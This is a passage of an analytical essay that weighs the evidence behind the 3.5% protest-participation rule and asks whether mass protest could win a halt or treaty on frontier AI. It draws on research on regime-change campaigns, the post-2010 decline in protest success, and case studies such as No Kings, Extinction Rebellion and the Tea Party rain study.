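Head counts are also too rough for such a precise cutoff. Researchers still struggle to count crowds, even with photographs, news reports and social media. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth helps to run, estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025. If the Palestinian estimate from 1990 had the same proportional margin, the true share could have been anywhere between 2% and 4.9%. If it was above 3.5%, the rule had an exception from the start.

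These problems don't weaken the broad association between a movement's size and its success, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. They do mean that organisers should attach no importance to the difference between 3% and 4%.

### Crowds that gather because the campaign is winning

A more serious objection is that people may turn out because a government is already failing, in which case large crowds are partly a result of its weakness.

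Chenoweth's 2013 talk describes how the size of a protest affects whether others join. A neighbour in a repressive country invites you to a demonstration at eight o'clock. At half past, you look out of the window. If you see six people you stay in, but if you see six thousand you might join them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this behaviour in 1978, as cmarmitage recounts in *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, with each person joining once enough others have.

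Suppose one person in a group of 100 will march alone, the next will march if one other person does, the next if two do, and so on. All 100 end up marching. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person marches, though opinion in the group has hardly changed. The size of a crowd depends heavily on who is willing to go early and how dangerous marching looks, and only loosely on how many people agree with the cause.

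Anything that weakens a government makes marching look safer, so it can produce both a large crowd and the government's collapse. Susanne Lohmann's study of Leipzig covered 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. The first marchers had strong grievances and came out when repression was most likely. Their turnout revealed how much opposition existed, and moderates joined as the risk fell. In Serbia in 2000, crowds converged on Belgrade after Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election.

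The Leipzig case also shows why the objection is only partly right. Each Monday's crowd made the next one safer, so the marches helped weaken the regime, and its weakness in turn let them grow. Peak turnout alone can't show how much each effect contributed. The odds of success above 3.5% therefore probably overstate what a movement would gain by somehow reaching 3.5% in a country where the government was in no trouble.

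Poland's Solidarity trade union gained ten million members, more than a quarter of the population, within months of its founding in 1980. Membership is not the same as peak participation, but few movements anywhere have matched that scale. The government still imposed martial law, and Solidarity came to power only in 1989. A movement trying to halt frontier AI development might not have nine years.

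### Aiming at the number

Nobody had proposed the 3.5% figure before 2013, so no earlier organiser was trying to reach it. Crowds of that size came after years of organising and training, and usually had broad public sympathy. A movement that knows the figure can try to reach it more directly, with online publicity and one very large demonstration. If large crowds predicted success because they were a sign of that organising, a crowd assembled without it may predict very little.

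Chenoweth, too, warns that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people set out to satisfy it. Organising only to hit a benchmark could produce "a loud but wildly unpopular minority", a phrase Tanner quotes from the 2020 paper. Chenoweth thinks momentum, organisation, strategic leadership and staying power are likely to matter as much as numbers, and that a campaign often needs them before it can get anywhere near 3.5%.

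In later research described by Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that a campaign aimed at the right supporters of a regime can set off a cascade of defections and win with very few participants. This is more encouraging than the 3.5% rule for a movement as small as the one against frontier AI, although the defectors were people such as business leaders who had been supporting governments.

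### The number in people

The rule's percentage hides how large the crowds would have to be in the countries that matter for frontier AI.

| Country | Population | 3.5% | 6% (Bahrain's level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 million | 2.4 million | 4.1 million |
| United States | 342 million | 12 million | 20.5 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 49 million | 84 million |

In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2,400 times the crowd at PauseAI's London rally in November 2026. In China, it is about the population of Spain.

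Most of the campaigns known to have passed 3.5% took place in countries much smaller than the United States or China. Of the seven successes named earlier, five were in countries with fewer than 20 million people, and the largest country was Egypt, which then had about a quarter of the present US population. In a country the size of Estonia or Georgia, a large part of the population can travel to the capital and back in a day. We can't tell from these cases what effect a crowd of 12 million would have in the United States, let alone whether 49 million people could assemble in China.

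For a treaty, it is unclear which population the 3.5% should refer to. The figure is based on each crowd's share of the population of the country in dispute, but a halt needs at least the American and Chinese governments to agree. Reaching 3.5% in both countries would take about 61 million people. Reaching it in Britain alone might sway the British government, but the five largest developers are all American-owned.

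### The No Kings protests

The No Kings movement has come closer to 3.5% than any other recent American campaign. In April 2025 the 50501 movement, one of the groups behind No Kings, said it was committed to reaching 3.5% participation and called transformative change at that level "inevitable".

The protests grew for nine months. The first national day, on 14 June 2025, took place at more than 2,150 sites. The consortium estimated that between 0.6% and 1.4% of the population took part, though a tally by data journalists was higher, at 4 to 6 million people. On 18 October 2025, as many as 7 million people took part, or about 2%. The usual figure for 28 March 2026 is 8 million, about 2.3%, but it is unconfirmed and includes marches in other countries. Many people regard that day as the largest single-day protest in American history. Even if the 8 million figure is accurate and the thousands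 of simultaneous rallies count as one event, turnout was 4 million short of the 3.5% threshold.

The organisers then changed course and designed the fourth national day, on 17 October 2026, to get people to vote early in the midterm elections. In some towns the crowd marched to a ballot drop box. The day had more than 3,000 events but was "vastly smaller than the first three", according to *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls* (Froomkin, 2026).

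The organisers judged it a success. Leah Greenberg of Indivisible, one of the main groups involved, said that early voting was up about 32% nationally on the 2022 midterms and 51% in postcodes that hosted an event. Organisers hold rallies where they have keen supporters, who would probably vote early anyway, so the gap doesn't show that the rallies caused the extra votes. Froomkin thinks the events raised turnout but that nobody can say by how much.

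Trump remained in office throughout. Froomkin also reports that the administration has moved to criminalise protest, with the Justice Department bringing conspiracy charges that lead to heavy sentences. This does not refute the 3.5% rule, since the protests never reached the threshold and, as protests against a president's conduct, would probably not have qualified for the dataset. The protests do give a sense of scale, since a movement with a nationally known opponent, the support of large unions and thousands of local groups got about two-thirds of the way to 3.5% at its peak, on the most generous count.

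All four national days fell on a Saturday, when most people could attend without missing work. Chenoweth described a more demanding kind of participation in a 2019 interview that Carlyle quotes, asking people to imagine 11.5 million Americans, then 3.5% of the population, engaged in something like mass noncooperation for nine to eighteen months.

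## Why have nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often since 2010?

Researchers agree that nonviolent campaigns have done worse since 2010 but disagree about why. About half of nonviolent campaigns since 1900 have succeeded, but the rate has varied widely. According to Chenoweth, nonviolent maximalist campaigns succeeded more than 40% of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, and as often as 65% of the time in the 1990s. Since 2010 they have succeeded less than 34% of the time. The success rate of armed campaigns fell even further, to 8%, so the advantage of nonviolent campaigns over armed ones grew even though they succeeded less often than before.

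The cause of the decline matters to people who want an AI treaty. A well-organised movement might recover the earlier success rate if movements have become worse at organising, but better organising may not be enough if the world around them has changed.

### How large the fall is

Chenoweth counted 96 new nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, far more than the previous record of 60 in the 2000s. If a third of those in the 2010s succeeded, that makes 32 victories. At success rates of 40% to 65%, the 2000s would have had 24 to 39. The number of victories therefore probably changed little, while the number of failures roughly doubled.

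Better records may explain some of those extra failures. Historians missed some early failures, but a movement that fails now leaves videos and news reports online. Chenoweth mentions easier access to information as one reason nonviolent campaigns seem more common. Easier access would also lower the measured success rate, because researchers would find more of the failures. Nobody has worked out how large this effect is.

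Chance probably can't explain the whole fall. If the campaigns were independent, a 34% success rate among 96 campaigns would be compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 44%. That range is well below the 65% of the 1990s, but it includes rates in the low forties, so the 2010s may have been only a little worse than some earlier decades.

The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the web page of Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, puts the failure rate since 2010 much higher, at about 90% for mass movements demanding democracy. The lab does not explain how it calculated this. The figure covers a narrower set of movements than the 34%, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

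### Governments that learn, and less pressure from abroad

One explanation is that governments have become better at handling unarmed uprisings because they now see them as a real threat. Chenoweth suggested this in an earlier paper, summarised by Waging Nonviolence (2017), a news site about protest movements. Several decades ago, mass protests often took rulers by surprise, but many governments now infiltrate movements to divide them.

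Rulers also copy one another, according to *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025). Many countries have adopted versions of Russia's 2012 "foreign agent" law, which the Russian government uses against organisations with foreign funding. When Georgia's government proposed a version in 2023, protesters forced it to withdraw the bill. The government passed the law in May 2024 despite renewed protests.

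Campaigns may have succeeded less often because some regimes are harder to remove. Chenoweth named Belarus, Iran, Russia, Syria, Turkey and Venezuela as examples of governments that had survived repeated challenges, but distrusts this explanation because observers tend to judge a regime's strength after they know whether a campaign succeeded. Many people thought Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan was immovable until protesters brought it down in 2019, and then they called it weak. Syria's government has since fallen too, though to armed rebels.

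Another explanation is that foreign governments now put less pressure on autocrats. The sociologist Daniel Ritter argued that after the Cold War, autocrats with Western patrons had to appear to respect human rights, which discouraged them from shooting protesters. Egypt's army, which relied on American aid, was very aware of foreign scrutiny during the 2011 uprising. Cebul thinks Western interest in promoting democracy has since faded, while China and Russia help their allies repress dissent with money, technology and diplomatic cover.

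Chenoweth gives this argument limited weight. The United States helped to install or keep in power the Shah of Iran, Mobutu in Congo and Pinochet in Chile, so it never reliably supported protesters. Chenoweth thinks the outcome of past campaigns depended much more on mass participation and on defections among soldiers and business leaders.

### Changes inside the movements

Chenoweth therefore mostly blames the movements themselves, starting with their size. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population in the 1980s and 2.7% in the 1990s, but only 1.3% since 2010.

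Movements also rely too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to call at short notice, and too little on general strikes and mass disobedience, which disrupt the economy. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government closed all but three checkpoints. Chenoweth gives no figures for how much the mix of tactics has changed, so this explanation rests on examples and general reasoning.

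Social media is probably part of the reason. A movement can use it to fill a square with protesters within days, without building an organisation that can plan, negotiate or keep going after the first setback. It also makes activists easier for the police to find.

Finally, more than half of nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from 30% to 35% between the 1970s and 2010. Chenoweth argues that violence gives governments an excuse for a crackdown and makes it harder for protesters to appear as innocent victims. But failure may also cause violence. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) cites research by Ryckman in which nonviolent movements that contained violent groups were less likely to escalate if they were making progress. Some of the new violent fringes may therefore belong to campaigns that were already losing.

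Holmberg, then a graduate student at Uppsala University, tested part of Chenoweth's account by comparing campaigns from 1945–1999 with campaigns from 2000–2013. The later ones were worse at mobilising people and at exploiting their opponents' dependence on others, such as soldiers, workers and trading partners. This supports Chenoweth only weakly, because the data stop in 2013, before most of the recent failures. Holmberg could not test the explanations about street protest and social media because the available data either lacked the information or did not go back far enough.

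### A golden age that ended

Averages for each decade cannot show whether protest itself became less effective or whether other things about the countries had changed. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, tackled this with a model of every autocracy between 1900 and 2019. For each country and year, they estimated the chance that the country would become a democracy:

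Pr(transition) = f(θ × M + β × x)

M equals 1 if the country had a mass campaign for democracy in that year or the two years before, and 0 otherwise. A campaign counted if it had at least 1,000 participants within a year. x stands for the country's income per person, its population and how long it had been an autocracy, and f turns the total into a probability. A transition means that the country's score for electoral democracy, which experts rate from 0 to 1, rose above 0.4.

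The key parameter is θ, the strength of the link between protest and democracy. Most earlier studies estimated one value of θ for the whole period. Dahl and colleagues let it vary from year to year, which improved the model's fit far more than letting the effect of income, population or any other factor vary.

Research by Ida Rudolfsen, Marianne Dahl and colleagues found no detectable link between mass protest and a transition to democracy for most of the twentieth century. A clear link appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and became undetectable again by about 2014. In allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026), Rudolfsen and Dahl call this period a golden age that lasted until roughly the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa in 2011.

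The team then checked whether a few famous cases had produced the pattern. They had to relabel more than 20 randomly chosen successes from the golden age as failures before the peak noticeably flattened, and about ten failures after 2010 as successes before the decline shrank substantially. The decline is therefore less robust than the peak, but ten coding errors or near misses would still be a lot. The pattern also held when they left out each region in turn, used a different measure of democratisation or switched to NAVCO's list of campaigns.

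Becoming a democracy is a harder test than the one Chenoweth uses, because a campaign can remove one dictator and end up with another. Dahl and colleagues therefore also looked at whether rulers lost power. Mass protest made this more likely for most of the twentieth century. In Ethiopia in 1974, for example, protests and strikes helped overthrow Emperor Haile Selassie, though a military dictatorship replaced him. The link faded around 2010. On this evidence, protest since then has not brought democracy or regularly removed rulers.

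### Which explanations fit the timing

Dahl and colleagues agree with Chenoweth that mobilisation became less effective but dispute the reasons. In their data, the average campaign shrank during the golden age and grew again after 2010, the opposite of what we would expect if size explained the trend.

Chenoweth and Dahl's team measured size differently, though. Chenoweth's figure is the average share of the population, and a few small countries with high turnout could have raised it in the 1990s. Dahl and colleagues sorted campaigns into brackets by number of people, with everything above a million in the top bracket. A million people is about 5% of Chile and less than 1% of Egypt, so crowds can grow in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of the population. In NAVCO's data, the team found that the typical campaign was slightly smaller in the 2000s and 2010s than in the previous two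 decades. They suspect this is because researchers have become better at spotting small movements.

Other features of movements don't match the timing of the decline any better. Campaigns in the golden age drew on fewer social groups than earlier campaigns and were less likely to have coordinated leadership. The share with coordinated leadership rose after 2010, when campaigns began to succeed less often.

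Organising can still help. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen (2024), in *The Pillars of Protest*, concluded that large campaigns with varied tactics and broad coalitions are more likely to succeed. A large, broad campaign in 2015 probably had better odds than a small one that year, but both may have had worse odds than similar campaigns in 1995.

Whether repression explains the decline is harder to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, physical repression in autocracies with mass campaigns averaged 0.78 in the 1970s, 0.54 in the 1990s and 0.45 in the 2010s, so governments did not generally become more brutal. Official control over civil society groups averaged 0.62 in the 1980s, 0.48 in the 1990s and 0.51 in the 2010s. Dahl and colleagues describe the latest level as well below that of the golden age, which is true of the 1980s but not of the 1990s, when protest was most effective. Still, the rise since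 the 1990s looks too small to account for the decline. These ratings cover whole countries, so they would probably miss a government that planted informers in one movement or bought off a few generals. They are therefore easier to reconcile with the idea that regimes have learned than with the idea that they have become more violent.

Dahl and colleagues think foreign influence is a plausible cause of the decline but have not tested it. In the 1980s, American pressure on Ferdinand Marcos to hold early elections in the Philippines helped set off the protests and defections that ended his rule. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms weakened communist parties across Eastern Europe, and lenders sometimes made political reform a condition of helping African governments. But when Egypt's army overthrew the elected president in 2013, the United States did not suspend aid.

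Chenoweth's objection that Washington backed many dictators during the Cold War fits this explanation quite well, because mass protest rarely led to democracy in those years. But Chenoweth dates the faster American retreat from Donald Trump's election in 2016, which was too late to have started a decline that began around 2000.

Dahl and colleagues also argue that a good explanation must cover the years before the 1980s. Social media does not meet this requirement, since it did not exist when protest was failing to bring democracy in the 1960s. But the requirement seems too strict for the decline Chenoweth describes, because protest did help to remove rulers before the 1980s, and something new could explain why it stopped doing so. The team also did not compare strikes with marches, which leaves one of Chenoweth's main explanations untested.

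### Have the methods failed or narrowed?

Maksimovic and Raqib, who work with activists, defend nonviolent methods while accepting much of the criticism. Their *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026) argues that regimes have modernised their repression while movements have reduced nonviolent struggle to street protest and mistaken "visibility for leverage". They want movements to relearn noncooperation and share lessons about newer forms of repression. In a shorter article, they call the problem an "innovation gap" and say the underlying theory still holds.

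Jamila Raqib wrote in the Albert Einstein Institution's *AEI’s Jamila Raqib in Waging Nonviolence* that marches and rallies "rarely force change on their own". The campaign against Pinochet in Chile combined student boycotts, labour strikes and underground media.

They also think that researchers measure success too narrowly, by asking whether a leader fell in a single round of protest. Judged over a longer period, some failures, such as the First Intifada, would probably count as partial successes. Some successes would also look worse, such as Sudan's 2019 uprising, because the army took back full control in 2021.

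Maksimovic and Raqib have spent much of their careers teaching and supporting these methods, so it is unsurprising that they blame the decline on how movements use them. They could still be right, but a loss of skill in organizing strikes would not explain why mass protest rarely produced democracy for a long period before the 1980s.

### The uprisings of 2025 and 2026

The main datasets stop in 2019, so recent uprisings offer a rough check on the trend. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how young people angry about corruption led many of these uprisings. The table combines that account with the one in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* (Thaler, 2026) and shows the situation in early 2026.

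| Country | Did the leader lose power? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal | Yes | Activists picked an interim prime minister through a poll on Discord, a chat platform, and voters then turned to a new party |
| Madagascar | Yes | The army took over in a coup |
| Peru | Yes | Protesters demanded that the new president resign as well |
| Serbia | No | Protests had lasted for more than a year |
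| Morocco | No | Police arrested thousands of people who wanted better schools and hospitals |
| Kenya | No | Dozens died in 2024 and again in 2025, with little change in policy |
| Tanzania | No | A crackdown after an election killed more than a thousand people |

Three of the seven uprisings removed a leader, which is slightly better than the rate for the 2010s. The comparison is rough, because these are the uprisings that attracted attention and Morocco's protesters were not trying to bring down their king. Thaler adds other failures, including Iran, where the authorities responded to a recent wave of protests with mass repression.

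Even so, protests seem to be toppling rulers more often than Dahl and colleagues' results for the 2010s suggest. Protesters also drove out the governments of Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. Their youth may have helped. Chenoweth and Cebul report that between 1990 and 2020, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 56% of the time when more than half of the people on the front line were young, compared with 35% for the other campaigns in their table.

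Nepal does not fit easily with Chenoweth's explanation of the decline. The movement was leaderless and organised online, and it quickly became violent. Rioters took over a peaceful march, and the next day a crowd burned down the parliament. Chenoweth and Cebul accept that violent protest can force change in the short term but say it seldom leads to stable democracy. Madagascar looks more like Ethiopia in 1974, because soldiers took power after its president fell.

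### Which success rate to start from

Campaigners who quote the 53% success rate from the original data overstate the rate since 2010 by more than half. The 53% figure includes the 1980s and 1990s, when the Soviet bloc was collapsing and American governments had less reason to support friendly dictators. Nobody has shown that a movement can recreate those conditions.

A group that is just starting has even less than a 34% chance of success. Holmberg notes that NAVCO 2.1 includes only campaigns that reached at least 1,000 participants and had organisations linking their events, so it omits many groups that failed before getting that far.

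The golden-age study covers only autocracies. It gives little reason to expect that protests in Beijing could change Chinese policy, but it does not measure what protests can do in Washington or London. Protest can still influence democratic institutions. Cebul describes how demonstrations in South Korea in December 2024 pushed parliament to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol after he tried to impose martial law.

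For the movement against frontier AI, the more hopeful reading is that campaigns have been losing because they rely too heavily on marches and don't strike enough. The movement could respond by organising noncooperation, but so far it has mostly held rallies.

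## Does evidence about toppling governments apply to changing a policy?

The evidence applies only loosely. Nearly all the campaigns behind NAVCO's success rates sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, whereas a campaign for an AI treaty aims to get governments to adopt and keep a rule.

Researchers have also studied protest in democracies directly, mostly its effects on votes, opinions and attention, which are easier to measure than effects on policy. Their results suggest that protests far smaller than 3.5% of a population can shift an election, but that winning an expensive new law is much harder.

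### What NAVCO leaves out

Matthews (2020) pointed out in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* that the original dataset has no nonviolent campaign from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. The dataset includes Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia only for resistance to foreign occupation or Soviet rule. It has no strikes for higher pay, no campaigns for environmental laws and, apart from the struggle against apartheid, no civil rights campaigns. It therefore has no precedent for a movement that wants a law from an elected parliament.

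In a 2016 radio interview that Matthews quotes, Chenoweth asked whether anti-war and anti-nuclear campaigns, among others, succeed at similar rates, and answered "we don't know yet". In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2025), Chenoweth was no more definite, calling it "a totally different question" whether the 3.5% figure predicts anything outside the original sample.

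It is also easier to judge whether a campaign for regime change succeeded. According to PBS (2023), researchers left out causes such as women's suffrage because their success is harder to judge. British women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men only in 1928. A researcher would have to choose which date counted as victory.

None of this shows that mass mobilisation fails in democracies. Matthews thinks that nonviolence and broad coalitions probably help there too, but that the data provide no evidence either way.

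### Why a policy is a different target

A campaign to topple a ruler has to remove one person. Milošević lost power once the police and army stopped protecting him. An American law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, and a treaty under the Constitution needs two-thirds of the senators present. Campaigners can win over many of these people and still lose. Power over AI is a little more concentrated than this suggests, because a president can open talks with China or restrict chip exports without a new law. Changing one person's mind might therefore get a campaign quite far, but probably not to a lasting halt.

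South Korea's resistance to martial law in 2024 is a good example of mass action working quickly against a single target in a democracy. Chenoweth told Krugman that trade unions called people to parliament within hours and by morning could credibly threaten a general strike, which helped convince the generals that the president's plan would not work.

A resignation also happens only once, while an AI halt would have to hold year after year. Companies that lost money from it would have a reason to lobby against it long after most protesters had stopped protesting. The obstacles that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, which would give a halt some protection. Treaties are easier to undo, since American presidents have withdrawn from them on their own authority, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

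Elected governments also have more ways than autocrats to handle a protest. Matthews argues that autocrats have few options and tend to resort to repression, which can expose how weak their hold on power is. A democratic government can confine protest to harmless forms, draw a movement into endless consultation, offer its leaders jobs, or adopt a few of its demands to reduce pressure for the rest. It can also point out that it was elected.

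Marching is also safer in a democracy, so a big crowd is weaker evidence of commitment there, unless the protest is risky. In June 2025, about 175 No Kings protesters faced a hostile counter-protest in Gillette, Wyoming, in a county where more than 85% of voters chose Trump, and they protested again in October. Chenoweth thinks that kind of turnout may have different effects from a larger march in a place where most people agree with the protesters.

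Elections also help campaigners. Chenoweth told Krugman that even one day of very widespread protest can shift opinion, turnout and policy. These shifts are usually modest, Chenoweth said, but a modest shift can decide an American election because the candidate with the most votes wins the seat.

Finally, people who marched in Leipzig knew from their own lives what was wrong. Campaigners for an AI halt mainly fear something that has not happened yet, and most people can judge the danger only by listening to experts, who disagree. Some complaints about AI are more immediate, such as lost jobs and new data centres, but these lead as easily to demands for regulation or compensation as to demands for a treaty.

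Climate campaigners have had a similar problem, and protest may have helped them. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) argues that protests make people look for information and that people who understand the causes of climate change worry about it more. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) also found that climate protests in the United States and Europe raised Google searches and media coverage of the subject.

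### What Extinction Rebellion tried

Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that recently marched on Downing Street over AI, is the clearest case of a movement applying the 3.5% rule to policy. Matthews, who belongs to the group in New Zealand and wants it to succeed, collected its claims. On its American website, the group said that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" once 3.5% of the population resists for long enough. A New York video showed the words "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Roger Hallam, a co-founder, said it was illiterate in social science to say that success would not happen, but he also said that it was happening in a Western democracy for the first time. Matthews notes that these two statements are hard to reconcile.

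According to a University of Bristol policy blog, the strategy was to get 3.5% of people angry enough to protest in the streets, without having to convince 51% that the protesters were right. That might work against a dictator, but in a democracy a majority would have to keep electing governments that maintained the policy.

Rupert Read, a spokesperson for the group, made a similar criticism. He told supporters in December 2019 that the rule had never played out in a Western industrial democracy. He also told them not to aim for the number, a few months before Chenoweth gave a similar warning.

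According to Alcoe's *Extinction Rebellion*, the group demanded that governments declare a climate and ecological emergency, cut greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and create citizens' assemblies of randomly selected people to work out what to do. In April 2019 its members blocked roads in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over a thousand of them.

Within a year Britain had a version of each. On 1 May MPs approved a motion declaring a climate emergency. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, introduced it and credited an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism". In June Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. A citizens' assembly set up by committees of MPs met in early 2020. But the motion was not binding, the target was 25 years later than the group wanted, and the assembly could only advise. This looks a lot like the partial adoption that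 Matthews describes.

Extinction Rebellion also doesn't deserve all the credit. The government had asked its climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, just before the group launched. The share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% before the April protests to 29% immediately after, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's review. But the school strikes were also growing that spring, and Greta Thunberg, who started them, spoke in the British parliament in April.

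The disruption probably did little harm to the cause. Polling reported in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* found that such protests did not reduce public support for it. The same analysis suggests that raising concern about climate change may now achieve less in Britain, where concern is already high, and that protest might do more for neglected issues. If so, a less familiar danger such as superintelligence could be a better subject for protest than climate change. Extinction Rebellion itself fared worse. Parliament passed laws in 2022 and 2023 that gave police more power over disruptive protest, and at the start of 2023 the group announced that it would stop relying on public disruption.

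Extinction Rebellion never came close to mobilising 3.5% of Britain. New Zealand reached that figure on 27 September 2019, when an estimated 170,000 people joined a climate strike. Six weeks later its parliament passed a law with a 2050 net zero target, but it had been considering the bill since May. The law set a weaker target for methane from livestock, the main emission of the country's most powerful industry, and in 2025 the government announced that it would weaken that target further. One case proves little, but I see no sign in it that reaching 3.5% had a special effect.

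Matthews suggests that Extinction Rebellion neglected other methods, such as lobbying, occupying coal mines and persuading public bodies to declare climate emergencies. By June 2020, 1,732 jurisdictions with 820 million inhabitants had declared one. But a declaration requires almost nothing of a public body, and Matthews offers little evidence that any of these methods would have cut emissions faster.

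### Rain on the Tea Party

Protests tend to happen where opinion is already moving, so it is hard to tell whether they change anything. The comparison of early voting in postcodes with and without a No Kings event has this problem. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, avoided it by using differences in the weather.

The Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held its first big day of rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people turned out across 542 counties, roughly 0.14% to 0.26% of the US population. Rain keeps people at home, and after allowing for how often it rains in a place in April, whether it rained there that day is a matter of luck. The researchers therefore compared places that stayed dry with places that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain,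 adjusting for past election results, income, unemployment and other differences.

| Outcome | Average | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population at Tea Party rallies a year later | 0.070% | +0.065 points |
| Survey respondents who strongly supported the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12.0% | +5.7 points |
| Republican votes in 2010 House elections, as a share of county population | 15.0% | +1.04 points |
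| Democratic votes, as a share of county population | 12.8% | +0.14 points (not significant) |
| Republican share of the county vote | 52.5% | +1.55 points |
| Chance that a Democratic House member retired | 4.7% | +9.4 points |

Dividing the extra Republican votes by the extra protesters gives about 12 votes per protester, with a wide 95% interval of about 4 to 21. Even the low end means that the rallies influenced many people who did not attend. The researchers think this happened because people met at the rallies, formed local groups and then recruited their neighbours. The effect on members of Congress did not fade as better information arrived. It should have faded if the crowds had simply revealed how much support already existed, as in Lohmann's account of Leipzig.

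The team also checked rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced a combined effect as large. Some of the results still look shaky. The retirement effect is twice the average retirement rate, which is hard to believe at face value, and the effect on the Republican share of the county vote was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis without demographic controls. The figure of 12 votes per protester assumes that rain affected votes only by shrinking the crowds, but it may also have reduced press coverage directly.

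The effect on legislation was much smaller. Out of 24 votes that a conservative group scored in 2010, House members from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than those from rainy ones. The researchers note that many bills would have passed regardless.

The Tea Party's later record shows that a movement can win elections without getting the policies it wants. Republicans won the House in 2010 and tried for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, which the Tea Party hated, but the Senate rejected the last big attempt in 2017. The movement's allies won caps on federal spending in 2011, but Congress raised them repeatedly from 2013 onwards. The Tea Party also had advantages that the campaign for an AI halt lacks, above all a major party that already agreed with much of what it wanted. Neither major American party has adopted a halt as its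 policy.

### Speeches are easier to win than laws

Climate protest in Europe fits the same pattern. Hussain and colleagues found that the Fridays for Future school strikes increased support for Green parties in the 2019 European Parliament elections. In Britain, political scientists matched the strikes to the tweets and speeches of 553 MPs between 2017 and 2019. On the day of a strike in their constituency and the day after, MPs posted about 0.11 more climate tweets a day, compared with a 2019 average of 0.06. They did not talk about climate change more often in the House of Commons, even though climate action had support in all the main parties, which should have made it easy to respond.

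MPs as a group did mention climate change more than three times as often in the Commons in 2019 as in the previous two years. A comparison between constituencies can't show whether the national wave of protest caused that, because the wave would have affected every MP at once. The local effect was on something that takes an MP little effort.

Politicians' own views may shift a little too. In a 2017 experiment by Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, news reports of protests moved Belgian politicians towards the protesters' position by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and made them slightly more willing to say they would act.

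The American civil rights movement changed policy without toppling a government, winning laws in 1964 and 1965 that powerful people had fought for decades. In a 2020 study of black-led protests in that period, Omar Wasow linked nonviolent protests to more news coverage and more congressional speeches about civil rights, and found that violent ones shifted attention to law and order. But the movement also spent years on boycotts, lawsuits, lobbying and voter registration, so its victories do not show what demonstrations can do alone.

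The civil rights movement's sit-ins are perhaps the most useful precedent, because students refused to leave segregated lunch counters and the shops lost business while they stayed. Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews compared southern cities and found that sit-ins made desegregation much more likely. Cities were also more likely to desegregate where the movement had economic leverage and the opposition was weak. This is good evidence that disruptive protest can change a policy, though each shop could desegregate on its own, without waiting for Congress or a foreign rival to act.

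A visible tactic can also fail to put pressure on the people who decide. In the mid-1980s, American students built replica South African shantytowns on campus to get their universities to sell investments linked to apartheid. Matthews cites research by the sociologist Sarah Soule, who found that colleges with shantytowns sold more slowly than colleges without them. The shantytowns may not have caused the delay, since students may have built them where trustees were already refusing to sell. The tactic spread anyway, because it attracted press coverage and activists took the coverage as a sign that it worked.

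Recent work on protest in democracies puts more weight on who takes part than on how many. In *To Halt Democratic Backsliding, Protests Must Change the Balance of Power* (2026), an interview with ECPS, a European research centre on populism, Saskia Brechenmacher of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says protest can gain influence by bringing in people who had ignored politics, strengthening allies inside institutions and wearing away support for the governing coalition. The interview is about resistance to elected leaders who undermine democracy, but all three effects would also matter in a campaign for a law. A few thousand new voters in a marginal seat, or a group that the governing party counts on, could help campaigners more than a much larger crowd of people who already vote for the opposition.

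Protest alone is therefore likely to draw attention and sometimes change votes, and a campaign against frontier AI could do both with far fewer people than the 3.5% rule implies. But protest seldom wins a policy that costs a powerful industry a lot of money unless campaigners also have allies in government or some way to make refusal expensive. AI companies would have strong reason to fight a halt, because it would stop them from building the products they are spending most of their money to develop.

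## Have protest movements stopped a technology within a country or region?

Protest movements have stopped technologies within countries and regions, though seldom through protest alone. Campaigners kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of most European fields, prevented or shrank nuclear power programmes in several countries, and helped persuade the US Congress to cancel a supersonic airliner in 1971. All three industries had money and government support, as AI developers do. The campaigns succeeded when they reached an institution that could block the technology and would lose little by doing so, such as a supermarket chain, a court or a legislature voting on a subsidy. None of these campaigns stopped the technology worldwide.

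### Genetically modified crops in Europe

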